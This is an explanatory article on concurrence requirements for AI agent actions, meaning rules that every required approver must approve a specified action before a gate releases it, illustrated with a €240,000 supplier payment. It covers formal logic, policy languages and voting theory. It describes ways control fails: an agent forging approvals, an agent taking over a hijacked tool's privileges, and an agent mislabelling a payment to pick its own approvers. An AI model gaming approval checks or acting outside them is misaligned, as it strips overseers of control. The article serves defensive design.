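# Concurrence requirements: when every required approver must agree before an AI system acts

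## What a concurrence requirement is

A concurrence requirement is a rule that an action may go ahead only if every required approver has approved it. Armed forces and banks have long imposed such rules on people, and security agencies now recommend similar ones for AI systems.

For example, an employee who buys equipment for a company might use an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can operate tools such as email or a payment service without a person directing each step. An invoice arrives from a supplier the company has never paid before, and the agent proposes to send €240,000 to the supplier's account. The budget owner, who answers for the department's spending, must agree that the company ordered the goods and has the money for them. A treasury officer, who looks after the company's cash and bank accounts, must agree that the account belongs to the supplier. An automated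 sanctions check must also find no match between the payee and the official lists of people and firms that the company may not legally pay. The payment can go out only when all three have approved it, so it is blocked even if two approve and the third refuses or has not yet answered.

The *action* in this case is one fully specified operation, a payment of €240,000 to a particular account number for a particular invoice. An approval of just "pay the supplier" would leave the agent free to fill in the account number afterwards, and that is the detail a fraudster would most like to change.

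The *proposer* is whoever asks for the action, here the agent (other texts write "initiator" or "requester"). An *approver* is a person, an organisation or an automated check whose answer counts toward permission. The sanctions check only compares names with a list, but its result counts as much as the treasury officer's signature because the payment cannot happen without either. An action's *required set* is all the approvers whose approval it needs. An order for printer paper might have a required set of one person.

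The final component is the *gate*, which checks the approvals and is the only component that can release the action for execution. In this company, it could be a payment service that holds the bank credentials, while the agent can only submit requests to it. If the agent also had its own login to the bank, it might usually wait for the three approvals, but it could skip them if it were confused or hijacked.

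Approval steps in real systems are often weak. Kumaresan (2026), in a draft technical specification for signed approvals, describes steps that engineers improvise from a button in a chat tool or a flag inside one vendor's platform. In many designs, according to the draft, the service that requests an approval can also forge it. The draft's remedy is to let an agent propose an action in full detail but give it no means of authorising that action. Any concurrence requirement for AI systems needs at least this separation, because an agent that can forge approvals can act without the approvers' agreement.

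The payment requires all three approvals, but they do not compel it. The employee can still withdraw the request after all three have approved, and the bank can still turn it down.

### Advice, votes and consensus

Organisations have other ways of involving several people in a decision that are easy to mistake for concurrence. The weakest is *consultation*. Suppose the company requires staff to ask a lawyer about every new supplier, but lets the budget owner go ahead whatever the lawyer answers. The lawyer is an adviser, because an approver's objection would stop the payment.

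An AI agent can easily mistake advice or facts for permission, because all three reach it as text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within their permissions, gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy the report to Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory helps the agent make a choice the user has already permitted, while the request would widen that permission, which the document's writer has no power to do. Restricting a source to a fixed format does not solve the problem. If a workflow accepts only yes or no to the question "is this draft approved for external release?", a one-word "yes" can still release confidential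 data, so somebody must first have given the source the authority to answer. In the supplier case, a company register that confirms the supplier's address gives the treasury officer useful evidence but cannot approve the payment.

*Majority voting* is binding, but one approver's refusal can't block the action by itself. Under a majority vote, the budget owner and the treasury officer could have overridden the sanctions check and paid a firm that the law forbids the company to pay. Voting makes most sense when all the voters judge the same question, because the number of yes answers is then evidence of the right answer. The three approvers here judge different questions, and the budget owner's confidence that the goods were worth buying doesn't offset a match on a sanctions list. When approvers do judge the same question, such as three treasury officers checking one account number, the case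 for requiring every approval is weaker, and accepting any two of the three is a serious alternative.

In everyday use, *consensus* means that people have talked until nobody objects. Under a concurrence requirement, each approver must explicitly approve, whereas someone who stays quiet in a meeting may count toward a consensus. The approvers don't have to meet or share a reason. The treasury officer can still phone the budget owner to ask who the supplier is, and may well learn something useful. But if the treasury officer then approves because the budget owner sounded sure, both approvals rest on the budget owner's judgement alone.

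### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. US Air Force Minuteman missile officers worked in pairs in underground launch control centres. The launch keys were in a small red safe with two locks, and each officer could open only one. *Behind Blast Doors*, retired missile officer Wilderman's account of a day on duty, mentions that the locks came off the safe at each crew change, when the officers went through the keys and documents.

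The launch itself followed the same pattern. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two officers verified the order, took one key each and had to turn the keys in unison. The switches were twelve feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles also needed a second "vote" from either another launch control centre or an airborne command centre. The first crew could not launch without it, so this was not a majority vote.

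All of this restrained the crew but not the President, who alone could order a launch. The officers checked that the order was authentic, but the procedure gave them no say in whether it was wise. In general, requiring several approvals protects only the step they govern, not the steps before it. A company can require three approvals for every payment and still let one clerk edit the supplier records that the treasury officer uses to check the account number. The clerk then has much of the power that the three approvals were meant to divide.

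The U.S. Air Force applied the rule well beyond the launch keys. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) later replaced, called the rule the Two-Person Concept. It was meant to ensure that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. Each member of the team had to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and the team had a duty to stop one. Units had to report a violation whenever a lone individual in a restricted zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering took place.

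Both standards apply fairly well to AI systems. An approver who cannot tell a bad payment from a good one adds little beyond a signature. Under the Air Force's definition, an agent breaches the requirement as soon as it receives credentials to pay suppliers on its own, however well it behaves afterwards. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that evaluators testing an agent should examine both what it did and what unauthorised effects it could still have caused.

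Banking has a simpler version called *maker–checker*, or the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and a different employee, the checker, confirms it. The maker is the proposer, and the required set contains only the checker. The four eyes include the maker's, so two people see each transaction before it goes through. If the bank replaces the maker with an AI agent and keeps the same procedure, only one person sees it. This is one reason a company might want more than one approver for an agent's proposals, even where a single checker was enough for an employee's.

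The idea entered computer security in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included *separation of privilege* among eight principles for designing systems that many people share. They wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and they gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch as existing examples. Their reason was that, once the mechanism is locked, its owner can give the two keys to different programs, organisations or people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects.

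Each item in that phrase could occur in the supplier payment. The budget owner might approve the wrong request in a hurry (an accident), a forged letter might persuade the treasury officer that the account is genuine (a deception), or the treasury officer might take a bribe (a breach of trust). In each case, another approver must still agree before the money moves. But this protection depends on the accident or deception reaching only one approver. A single forged invoice that convinces both the budget owner and the treasury officer defeats two approvals at once, and the sanctions check will not catch it unless the fraudster's name is on a list. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

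Their paper also contains something close to a concurrence requirement in software. They imagined a user who wanted a file to change only if two users agreed. Ordinary file permissions could not express this, so they proposed wrapping the file in a small set of programs that alone could access it directly and could apply any rule the owner chose. That wrapper is a gate in the sense used above. Another of their eight principles requires a check on every access to every object, because a second, unguarded route, such as one to the bank, would let someone bypass the approvers.

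### Why AI agents raise the question now

For most of this history, a person decided what to propose and the machine carried it out, but an agent makes some of the decisions itself. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, the user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the specific operations as it gathers information, so two routes to the same goal can involve different data and have different effects outside the company. The employee who wrote "get the supplier paid" approved only the goal and may never have seen the account number, so that approval does not settle whether this particular transfer should happen.

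Agents also hold credentials that let them pay, delete and publish, and an error in any of these actions has usually taken effect by the time anyone notices it. A company can ask for its €240,000 back, but it then depends on banks and on a recipient who may have moved the money. Deleted records are gone unless someone kept a copy. Publication is the clearest case because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, withdrawing an agent's access does not recall information that a recipient already has. Reading the logs afterwards can show what went wrong and perhaps prevent the next error, but it does not reverse the first one, so auditing is a poor substitute for advance approval when an action is hard to undo.

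Schrock (2026) explicitly connects approval of agent actions to the two-person rule in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*. The document is a draft that no standards body has adopted, and its one author works at a company that develops approval tools for agents, so he has a product to promote. Schrock argues that agents are acquiring credentials sufficient for irreversible operations, and that requiring several people to approve lets an organisation give an agent real authority without creating a single point of failure. An agent taken over by an attacker cannot act alone, and neither can one approver who has been deceived or coerced. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument with an agent as one of the parties, and it holds under the same condition about separate keys.

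Government agencies have come to a similar position. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It includes a scenario that is nearly the same as the supplier case, but without the approvers. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor communications. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent's identity is on every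 entry.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures for how often such incidents happen. The agent in the scenario both prepares and approves payments, so whoever controls the agent controls the whole transaction. Under a concurrence requirement with a separate gate and three approvers, the same attacker could still have produced a convincing request, but the budget owner, the treasury officer and the sanctions check would all have had to approve it.

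The agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace people's ability to monitor them, so a supervisor who is watching may intervene too late. Requiring approval in advance makes the agent wait for the person. In their guidance, the agencies therefore tell organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and to let system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and both "multi agent consensus" and human approval for those with high stakes. They do not specify whether consensus means all of those agents or most of them.

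The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a transfer of €240,000 to an unfamiliar account is not such a task. A strict reading would rule out using the agent for the payment at all. A more permissive reading is possible if the gate is sound, because the agent then only prepares a request, and a bad request does little harm as long as the approvers catch it.

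## The formal statement that all required approvers must agree

In logical notation, a concurrence requirement takes one line:

Execute(a) → ∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a)

The gate releases an action only if every approver in that action's required set has approved it. In the formal statement, *a* is the action, such as the €240,000 supplier payment, and Execute(a) means that the gate releases it. R(a) is the required set, which for this payment is the budget owner, the treasury officer and the sanctions check. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in", so ∀i ∈ R(a) means "for every approver i in the required set". Approved_i(a) means that approver i has approved a, and the arrow means "only if".

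With three approvers, "for every" means the same as joining three conditions with "and": the budget owner has approved, and the treasury officer has approved, and the sanctions check has cleared the payee. A rule that accepted any two of the three would instead need a formula that counts approvals.

The letter *a* refers to the same action in all three places, so approval of a transfer to one account does not cover a transfer to another. The notation leaves out time, so "has approved" has to mean that the approval was in force when the action was released. An approval that arrives an hour after the payment does not count, nor does one that expired before it.

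### "Only if" and "if"

In the formula, execution implies approval by every required approver, so if any of them has not approved, the gate does not release the action. This protects the company from an unapproved payment, but it does not assure a waiting employee that the supplier will be paid, even if everyone approves. A gate that never releases anything because its network cable is broken still satisfies the formula.

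The reverse arrow gives a different rule:

(∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a)) → Execute(a)

Under this rule, three approvals are enough, and nobody outside the required set can hold up the payment. But the rule also allows the gate to pay invoices that nobody approved. A company that wants both guarantees can combine them into a biconditional, written ↔ and read "if and only if".

The biconditional is too strong for most AI actions, because a late withdrawal by the employee or a refusal by the bank would break it. It is more useful to apply the biconditional to an intermediate verdict and keep the one-way arrow for execution. The approvals are then complete if and only if everyone in R(a) has approved, and the gate releases a only if the approvals are complete. Schrock's draft for agent actions has this structure. It calls a set of approvals satisfied "if and only if" every check on its list passes,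 but it treats a satisfied set as evidence of approval. Whoever relies on that evidence still decides separately whether to authorise the action.

The two directions also need separate tests. An engineer who submits a payment, collects three approvals and sees the money move has tested the "if" direction. This test would not reveal whether the gate also pays with only two approvals. Of the eleven main test cases in Schrock's draft, two check that a verifier accepts a valid set of approvals. The other nine check that it rejects a defective set, which is the direction that matters for security.

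### When the required set is empty

Suppose the company gives its agent a new ability, issuing refunds, and nobody assigns any approvers to it. R(a) is then empty. The statement "every approver in R(a) has approved" is true, because it would be false only if somebody in R(a) had not approved. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*, and programming languages follow the same convention. Python's built-in `all`, for example, returns `True` for an empty list. A gate that checks the formula literally will therefore release every refund the agent requests.

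This can also happen without a new ability. A gate might look up "everyone with the role of treasury officer in the Lisbon office" and find nobody, because the only one resigned or someone misspelled the office's name. The administrative mistake then lets the agent act without approval, which is the opposite of what the company would want.

One repair is to add the missing condition to the formula:

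Execute(a) → (R(a) ≠ ∅ and ∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a))

Here ∅ is the empty set. Schrock does this, requiring a non-empty list of eligible approvers and a required count of at least one. The other repair is to have the gate block each kind of action by default until someone has decided what approvals it needs. Some actions, such as reading a public web page, may need none, but the company should record that decision explicitly so the gate can distinguish it from a list that nobody filled in.

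Neither repair catches a required set that is missing an approver but is not empty. If the treasury officer's post disappears from the staff directory and the gate drops it from the required set, the budget owner and the sanctions check remain, and the payment goes out with two approvals. It is safer to store the required roles themselves and block the payment when any of them is vacant.

### When the gate looks up the wrong set

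Software usually finds R(a) by assigning the action to a class, such as "payment to a new supplier", and then looking up the approvers for that class. Suppose the agent labels the €240,000 transfer "correction to an earlier payment", a class that needs only the budget owner's approval. The gate checks the formula only against the approvers it looked up, so the formula is true once the budget owner approves, even though it is false for the set of approvers the company intended.

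If R\*(a) is the intended set, the company is protected only when R\*(a) ⊆ R(a), that is, when every intended approver is in the set the gate uses. A misclassification that adds unnecessary approvers wastes their time, but one that omits an intended approver removes a protection and leaves no sign of the error, because every approval on record is genuine.

An agent that chooses the label effectively chooses its own approvers. Even without bad intent, a model trained to finish tasks may learn to choose "correction" because it gets payments through faster. This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents from deciding when approval is necessary. The gate can instead classify the payment using fields that determine its effect, such as the amount and whether the account number is already in the supplier records. To guard against a forged list, Schrock also requires the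 verifier to get the approval policy from its own authenticated source and reject any set of approvals that arrives with a different policy attached.

Correct labels may not be enough if the gate checks each action separately. Twenty-four transfers of €10,000 might each fall into a class that needs only one approval, although together they move the whole €240,000. To prevent this, the gate has to add up recent payments to the same account before it assigns the class.

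### Not approved is different from refused

The opposite of "all have approved" is "at least one has not approved":

¬(∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a)) is equivalent to ∃i ∈ R(a): ¬Approved_i(a)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The line applies whenever a required approval is missing, whether or not the approver has refused. The treasury officer may have rejected the payment, or may be on a flight and know nothing about it. In both cases the officer has not approved, so the gate must not release the payment.

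A programmer can easily get this wrong because rejections draw attention. A gate might store a field called `rejected`, set it to false when the request arrives, and release the payment if the field is still false when the agent queries the gate. This gate checks only that nobody has refused, which is a much weaker condition than every required approver having agreed.

The gate should still record refusals, because a refusal and a missing answer need different handling. A request can stay open while the treasury officer has not answered, but it should end once the officer refuses. Otherwise, the agent could keep resubmitting it until the officer approves it by mistake. In Schrock's draft, a refusal is a separate signed record, and an authorisation that an approver has denied can never become approved.

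### Silence as a third truth value

Each approver's answer can thus be in one of three states, and ordinary two-valued logic has room for only two. The logician Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic adds the value *unknown*. Its table for "and" is as follows:

| and | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

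In the table, a missing answer makes the result unknown only if it could change the result. If the budget owner has approved and the treasury officer has not answered, the result is unknown because it depends on the officer. If the budget owner has refused, the result is false whatever the officer answers. Ranking the values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true and taking the lowest gives the same results. Kleene's *weak* logic instead makes the result unknown whenever any part is unknown, so a refused payment would stay pending until the last approver replied.

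A gate that uses the strong table should release the action on true, close the request on false and keep waiting on unknown, perhaps until a time limit. It must not treat unknown as permission. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses whenever an approval is missing, unreadable or in doubt. A sanctions check that crashes before returning a result counts as unknown, like an approver who has not answered, because the company does not know what the result would have been.

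"Everyone says yes" requires the conjunction to be true, while "no one objects" requires only that it not be false. The two rules give the same result whenever every approver has answered, so testing only those cases cannot distinguish them. But three approvers with three possible states each can produce 27 combinations. "Everyone says yes" releases the payment in one of them, and "no one objects" releases it in eight, including the one in which all three approvers are silent.

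The difference matters most when someone is trying to get a bad payment through. If an attacker stops a notification from reaching the treasury officer, a concurrence requirement means the payment is only delayed, while a no-objection rule means it can go ahead without the officer having any say.

Non-objection is a different rule from concurrence, but it is reasonable for some decisions. A company might let an agent publish a page on its internal website unless an editor objects within a day, because the editor can take the page down afterwards. The UN Security Council lets a resolution pass when a permanent member abstains.

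### What XACML and Cedar permit by default

Organisations often write permissions in a dedicated policy language, and software then checks each request against the policies. The standards consortium OASIS publishes one of the best known of these languages, XACML, as *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). Its committee has also drafted a successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which keeps XACML's model but does not depend on the XML file format.

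A rule in either language can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule does not cover this request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented an answer). A *combining algorithm* then turns the results of several rules into one decision. As its name suggests, the deny-overrides algorithm lets a single Deny override any number of Permits, so it might express concurrence.

Suppose the company writes one rule per approver, which returns Permit if that approver has approved, Deny if the approver has refused and NotApplicable if there is no answer yet. The budget owner approves and the other two have not answered. Deny-overrides combines the resulting Permit, NotApplicable and NotApplicable into Permit, so the payment goes out on one approval. A 2013 summary of XACML 3.0 on an OASIS mailing list gives Permit as the result of combining Permit with NotApplicable, and the pseudo-code in the 2026 draft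 still does.

Errors can have the same effect. The draft distinguishes errors in rules that could only have returned Permit from errors in those that could have returned Deny. Under deny-overrides, an error of the first kind does not stop another rule's Permit from deciding the request. If the treasury officer's rule can only return Permit and it crashes, the budget owner's approval is still enough.

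OASIS's draft defines seven combining algorithms, and none of them requires every rule to return Permit. Permit-unless-deny requires only that no one objects, so it returns Permit even when there are no rules. Deny-unless-permit is less strict than its name suggests, because a single Permit is enough whatever the other rules return.

Cedar, a policy language designed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), has only one way to combine policies. Its reference guide for version 4.5 describes two kinds of policy, `permit` and `forbid`. According to Cedar's documentation, a request is denied unless a `permit` policy grants it, and any satisfied `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. One satisfied `permit` is therefore enough to allow a request if no `forbid` is satisfied. The rule already matters for agents, because AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how to use the language to control agents'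 tool calls on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service.

Some research languages do have a combining algorithm for agreement. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (Margheri, Pugliese and Tiezzi, 2015) describes FACPL, a language whose strong-consensus algorithm returns permit only if all the elements do. Oddly for this purpose, two approvals and one refusal produce *indeterminate*, where Kleene's table gives false. The payment stays blocked as long as the gate fails closed, but the result does not show that an approver refused.

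The following table compares these rules for the supplier payment, with one rule per approver and silence recorded as "does not apply".

| Answers | Concurrence | Permit-unless-deny | Deny-overrides | Cedar | Strong-consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | Release | Permit | Permit | Allow | Permit |
| One approval, two silent | Wait | Permit | Permit | Allow | Indeterminate |
| Three silent | Wait | Permit | NotApplicable | Deny | Not-applicable |
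| Two approvals, one refusal | Refuse | Deny | Deny | Deny | Indeterminate |

The default rules in XACML and Cedar work as designed. They combine separate grounds for access, and one good ground is normally enough. For example, an employee who may read a file as a member of the finance team does not also need permission as a member of the legal team. OASIS's draft mentions that a high-value financial transaction may require approval from several individuals acting in different capacities. XACML can represent those individuals, but the policy's author has to write the requirement.

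### Writing "forbid unless approved"

The way to express concurrence in these languages is to turn each missing approval into a prohibition. In Cedar, the company writes one policy that permits the agent to make payments and one prohibition for each required approver. The treasury officer's looks like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"procurement",
        action == Action::"pay", resource);

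forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.approvals.contains("treasury officer") };
```

With similar prohibitions for the budget owner and the sanctions check, Cedar allows the payment only if no prohibition applies. A prohibition applies when its approver has not approved, so the condition is that there is no approver who has not approved. That is the same as saying that every approver has approved:

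¬(∃i ∈ R(a): ¬Approved_i(a)) is equivalent to ∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a)

If an approver doesn't respond, the payment is now blocked, because the prohibition applies until that approver approves. The company could instead require all three approvals in the condition of the `permit` policy, but that works only while no other `permit` policy covers payments. If a colleague later writes a broad one, such as "the procurement agent may do anything in the purchasing system", that policy would allow the payment without the approvals. The three prohibitions would still block it, because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

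But prohibitions in Cedar have their own weakness, because the engine ignores a policy whose evaluation produces an error, as Cedar's security guide warns. Suppose a software update leaves the `approvals` field out of the request. Each prohibition then fails when it tries to read the missing field, Cedar skips all three, and the `permit` policy allows the payment without any record of approval. The policy author can prevent this error by first testing whether the field exists, with the condition `context has approvals && context.approvals.contains("treasury officer")`. If the field is missing, the condition is false and the prohibition applies.

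The same encoding behaves differently in XACML or ACAL. The company writes one rule that permits the payment and a Deny rule for each missing approval, and combines them with deny-overrides. If a Deny rule crashes while the other rule returns Permit, the result is Indeterminate. To get a definite refusal, the company can make this policy the only one inside an outer policy that uses deny-unless-permit. The outer policy then returns Deny unless the inner policy returns Permit. OASIS's draft recommends this arrangement for the top level.

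ACAL can also compare the two lists directly. Its function `all-of-any` takes a comparison and two lists, and returns true if every item in the first list matches at least one item in the second. This expresses the concurrence formula when the comparison is "equals", the first list contains the required approvers, and the second contains the approvals received. Three copies of the budget owner's approval do not satisfy it, because the treasury officer still has no match. Swapping the lists is a serious error, because the function then checks only that everyone who approved was required to, so one required approver's approval is enough. An empty list of required approvers is a problem here as well, because the function then returns true even if nobody has approved.

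Both languages rely on the surrounding system to supply the approvals. According to AWS, a Cedar condition for an agent can refer to the parameters of a tool call. The agent normally fills in those parameters, so if `approvals` were one of them, it could enter three names and satisfy every condition. The gate has to build the list from records that the agent cannot write to.

AWS reports that it used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine denies by default, lets `forbid` override `permit` and returns the same decision regardless of the order in which it evaluates the policies. Because these proofs cover how the engine combines policies, they cannot show that the company wrote a prohibition for the sanctions check.

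### Joint principals

XACML and Cedar handle concurrence indirectly, through conditions on a request. An older logic treats the group of approvers as a single party that can make statements. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) developed it in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* for networks in which a server must decide whether to obey a request that may have passed through several people and machines.

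The logic calls any source of statements a *principal*. A user, a computer or a cryptographic key can be one. "A says s" means that principal A makes the statement s, which may be a command such as "make this payment". Two principals A and B can form a joint principal, written A ∧ B, and an axiom fixes what it says:

(A ∧ B) says s ≡ (A says s) ∧ (B says s)

The symbol ≡ means that the two sides are always either both true or both false. The first ∧ joins two principals, and the last is the ordinary "and" between two statements. So the joint principal says "make this payment" exactly when both members say it. Abadi and colleagues note that A and B need not make the request in concert.

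To describe authority, the logic defines "A controls s" as "if A says s, then s". For a command, this means that the server will obey A. The company can give control of the payment to the joint principal of its three approvers, while giving it to none of them alone. If T is the treasury officer, B the budget owner, C the sanctions check and s the payment, the reasoning behind a release goes as follows:

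1. The server holds the entry (B ∧ T ∧ C) controls s.
2. The three approvals arrive: B says s, T says s and C says s.
3. By the axiom, (B ∧ T ∧ C) says s.
4. By the definition of "controls", s follows, and the server makes the payment.

If T has not said s, step 3 fails. But the entry in step 1 is an "if" rule, which makes the three approvals sufficient but not necessary. The "only if" half comes from the rest of the access control list, the server's record of whom it trusts on s. A request needs to match only one entry in that list. If an administrator adds the entry "B controls s" for convenience, the budget owner can make the payment alone, despite the joint entry.

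Abadi and colleagues give a procedure for checking requests against such a list, and prove that, for lists in a restricted form, it grants a request exactly when the logic supports granting it. If the list contains only the joint entry, and there are no other facts about who may speak for whom, the procedure therefore refuses a request from the budget owner alone. This refusal is the "only if" half of the formal statement, and establishing it requires knowing the whole list.

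The logic also distinguishes silence from refusal without a third truth value. "¬(T says s)" means the treasury officer has not approved the payment, while "T says ¬s" means the officer has stated that the payment should not happen. In both cases, the joint principal does not say s.

The mathematical model behind the axiom shows why adding approvers makes a joint principal harder to satisfy. Each principal has a set of possible situations, and it says s if s holds in all of them. The set for A ∧ B is the union of A's set and B's set, so the joint principal says only what both members say. The empty-set problem recurs for a joint principal with no members. Its set of situations would be empty, and every statement holds throughout an empty set, so it would say everything, including "make this payment". The basic notation avoids this by building joint principals only from named ones.

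Groups need more care because the logic can express that A speaks for a group G, meaning that whatever A says, G says too. Suppose the company lists the joint principal "finance group ∧ treasury group", and one manager belongs to both. The manager's single statement counts as a statement by each group, so the joint principal has spoken and the payment goes out with one person's approval. The axiom guarantees only that every named principal has spoken, even if one person spoke for all of them.

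The logic also distinguishes an approver from an agent acting for that approver. "B for A" means B acting on A's behalf with A's delegation, and it is a different principal from A. If the treasury officer delegates routine correspondence to an AI assistant, the assistant's approval comes from "assistant for treasury officer". Under Abadi and colleagues' procedure, that does not match an entry that names the treasury officer alone, so the company must decide separately whether to accept it. The distinction is lost if the officer gives the assistant the officer's own signing key, because the server then receives the same signed statement from either of them.

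## Thresholds, vetoes and mandatory approvers

A joint principal speaks only when every member speaks, but a company can set an easier condition. Suppose three treasury officers, X, Y and Z, check the same account number, and the company accepts approval from any two of them. This is a *threshold rule*, or k-of-n rule, with k = 2 and n = 3. In logical notation it is an "or" of three "and" conditions:

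(X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ Z)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and each bracket contains one pair of officers whose approval is enough. Full concurrence needs only one bracket, (X ∧ Y ∧ Z). A 3-of-5 rule needs ten, one for each possible group of three.

Neither formula contains a "not", so both rules are *monotone*, meaning that an extra approval never turns a yes into a no. A gate with a monotone rule can release the payment as soon as X and Y have approved, because Z's approval could not change the result. If the network loses an approval, the gate may wrongly block a payment, but it will not wrongly release one. A programmer can break this property by testing whether the number of approvals *equals* two instead of whether it is at least two. The gate then blocks the payment if all three officers approve before it counts.

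### Winning coalitions and veto players

Game theorists study monotone rules as *simple games*. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) defines a simple game as a set of players and a function that labels every subset of them, called a *coalition*, as winning or losing. A winning coalition must stay winning when more players join it. For an approval rule, the players are the approvers, and a coalition wins if its members' approvals are enough to permit the action. A simple game specifies only which coalitions have the power to act and involves no strategy.

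A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. Under the 2-of-3 rule, each pair of officers is a minimal winning coalition, while all three together win with one member to spare. A *veto player* belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing can pass without that player. An auditor can find the veto players by listing the minimal winning coalitions and looking for names that appear in all of them.

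| Rule | Minimal winning coalitions | Veto players | Winning coalitions (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | XYZ | X, Y and Z | 1 |
| X, and either Y or Z | XY, XZ | X | 3 |
| Any two | XY, XZ, YZ | none | 4 |
| Any one | X, Y, Z | none | 7 |

Full concurrence is the extreme case, in which everyone is a veto player and only one coalition wins. If the list of players also includes colleagues whose approval isn't required, more coalitions win, because those colleagues can join without changing the result. The required approvers are still the only minimal winning coalition, and *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) uses that property to define a *unanimity game*.

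A veto is only the power to block. Under the second rule in the table, X can stop every payment but cannot release one alone. A player who can do both, as a sole approver can, is a *dictator*. The definition in *On Dedekind's problem for complete simple games* (2010) also requires the empty coalition to lose. That condition rules out the refund case, in which an empty set of required approvers let the agent act without approval.

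Low thresholds can make two conflicting instructions valid, which full concurrence prevents. Under a 2-of-4 rule, for example, two managers can raise an agent's spending limit while the other two lower it. Valentiner and Volić call a game *proper* if the members outside a winning coalition can never form another one. Any threshold above half is proper, and so is full concurrence, because two winning coalitions always share at least one member, who would have to approve both instructions.

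### Combining a threshold with a mandatory approver

The company may want two of its three treasury officers to approve a payment, but never want them to override the sanctions check, C. It can make C mandatory and keep the threshold for the officers:

C ∧ ((X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ Z))

Software that counts points can express the same rule. If C has two points, each of the three officers has one, and a payment needs four, then C and any two officers reach four. The three officers without C reach only three, as do C and one officer.

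Points cannot express every reasonable rule, however. Suppose an agent may sign a contract if both finance managers or both lawyers approve, but not if only one manager and one lawyer do. Each permitted pair must have at least the quota of q points, so the four people's points must total at least 2q. But the four people can also be split into two pairs of one manager and one lawyer. Each of those pairs must have fewer than q points, so the same total must be less than 2q. No set of points can satisfy both conditions. Valentiner and Volić give this argument for four unnamed players and mention the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution as a real rule that no points can reproduce. A company with such a rule needs approval software that accepts "and" and "or" conditions directly.

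### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council is the best-known body that combines a threshold with mandatory approvers. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. For non-procedural decisions, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

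Read literally, the rule makes each permanent member a veto player. There are 210 minimal winning coalitions, each consisting of all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, count 848 winning coalitions of any size, out of 32,768 possible coalitions. They also show that the rule is equivalent to a points system in which each permanent member has seven points, each elected member has one, and a proposal needs 39 to pass. All five permanent members and four elected ones have 39 points, while four permanent members and all ten elected ones have only 38.

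The threshold of nine gives the elected members some influence. If five votes were enough, the permanent members could pass anything they agreed on, and the other ten votes would never matter. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's rules, when the Charter's drafters discussed the threshold for the original Council of eleven, the British objected that a simple majority would require only one vote beyond those of the permanent members. The drafters eventually chose seven. A company can make the mistake they avoided by requiring "any two approvals, including those of the treasury officer and the sanctions check" from a list that also includes the budget owner, whose answer can then never change the result.

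#### Measuring each member's power

A member with seven points does not necessarily have seven times the power of a member with one. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power in which members vote yes one after another in a random order. The member whose vote completes a winning coalition is *pivotal*, and a member's share of power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

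An elected member is pivotal only when voting ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. The calculation is short:

1. The chance that a given elected member votes ninth is 1/15.
2. The other fourteen members can form 3,003 different groups of eight to vote earlier. Of these, 84 contain all five permanent members.
3. The elected member's share is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019.

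The ten elected members together have about 0.019. The permanent members divide the rest equally, which gives each about 0.196, or 105 times an elected member's share.

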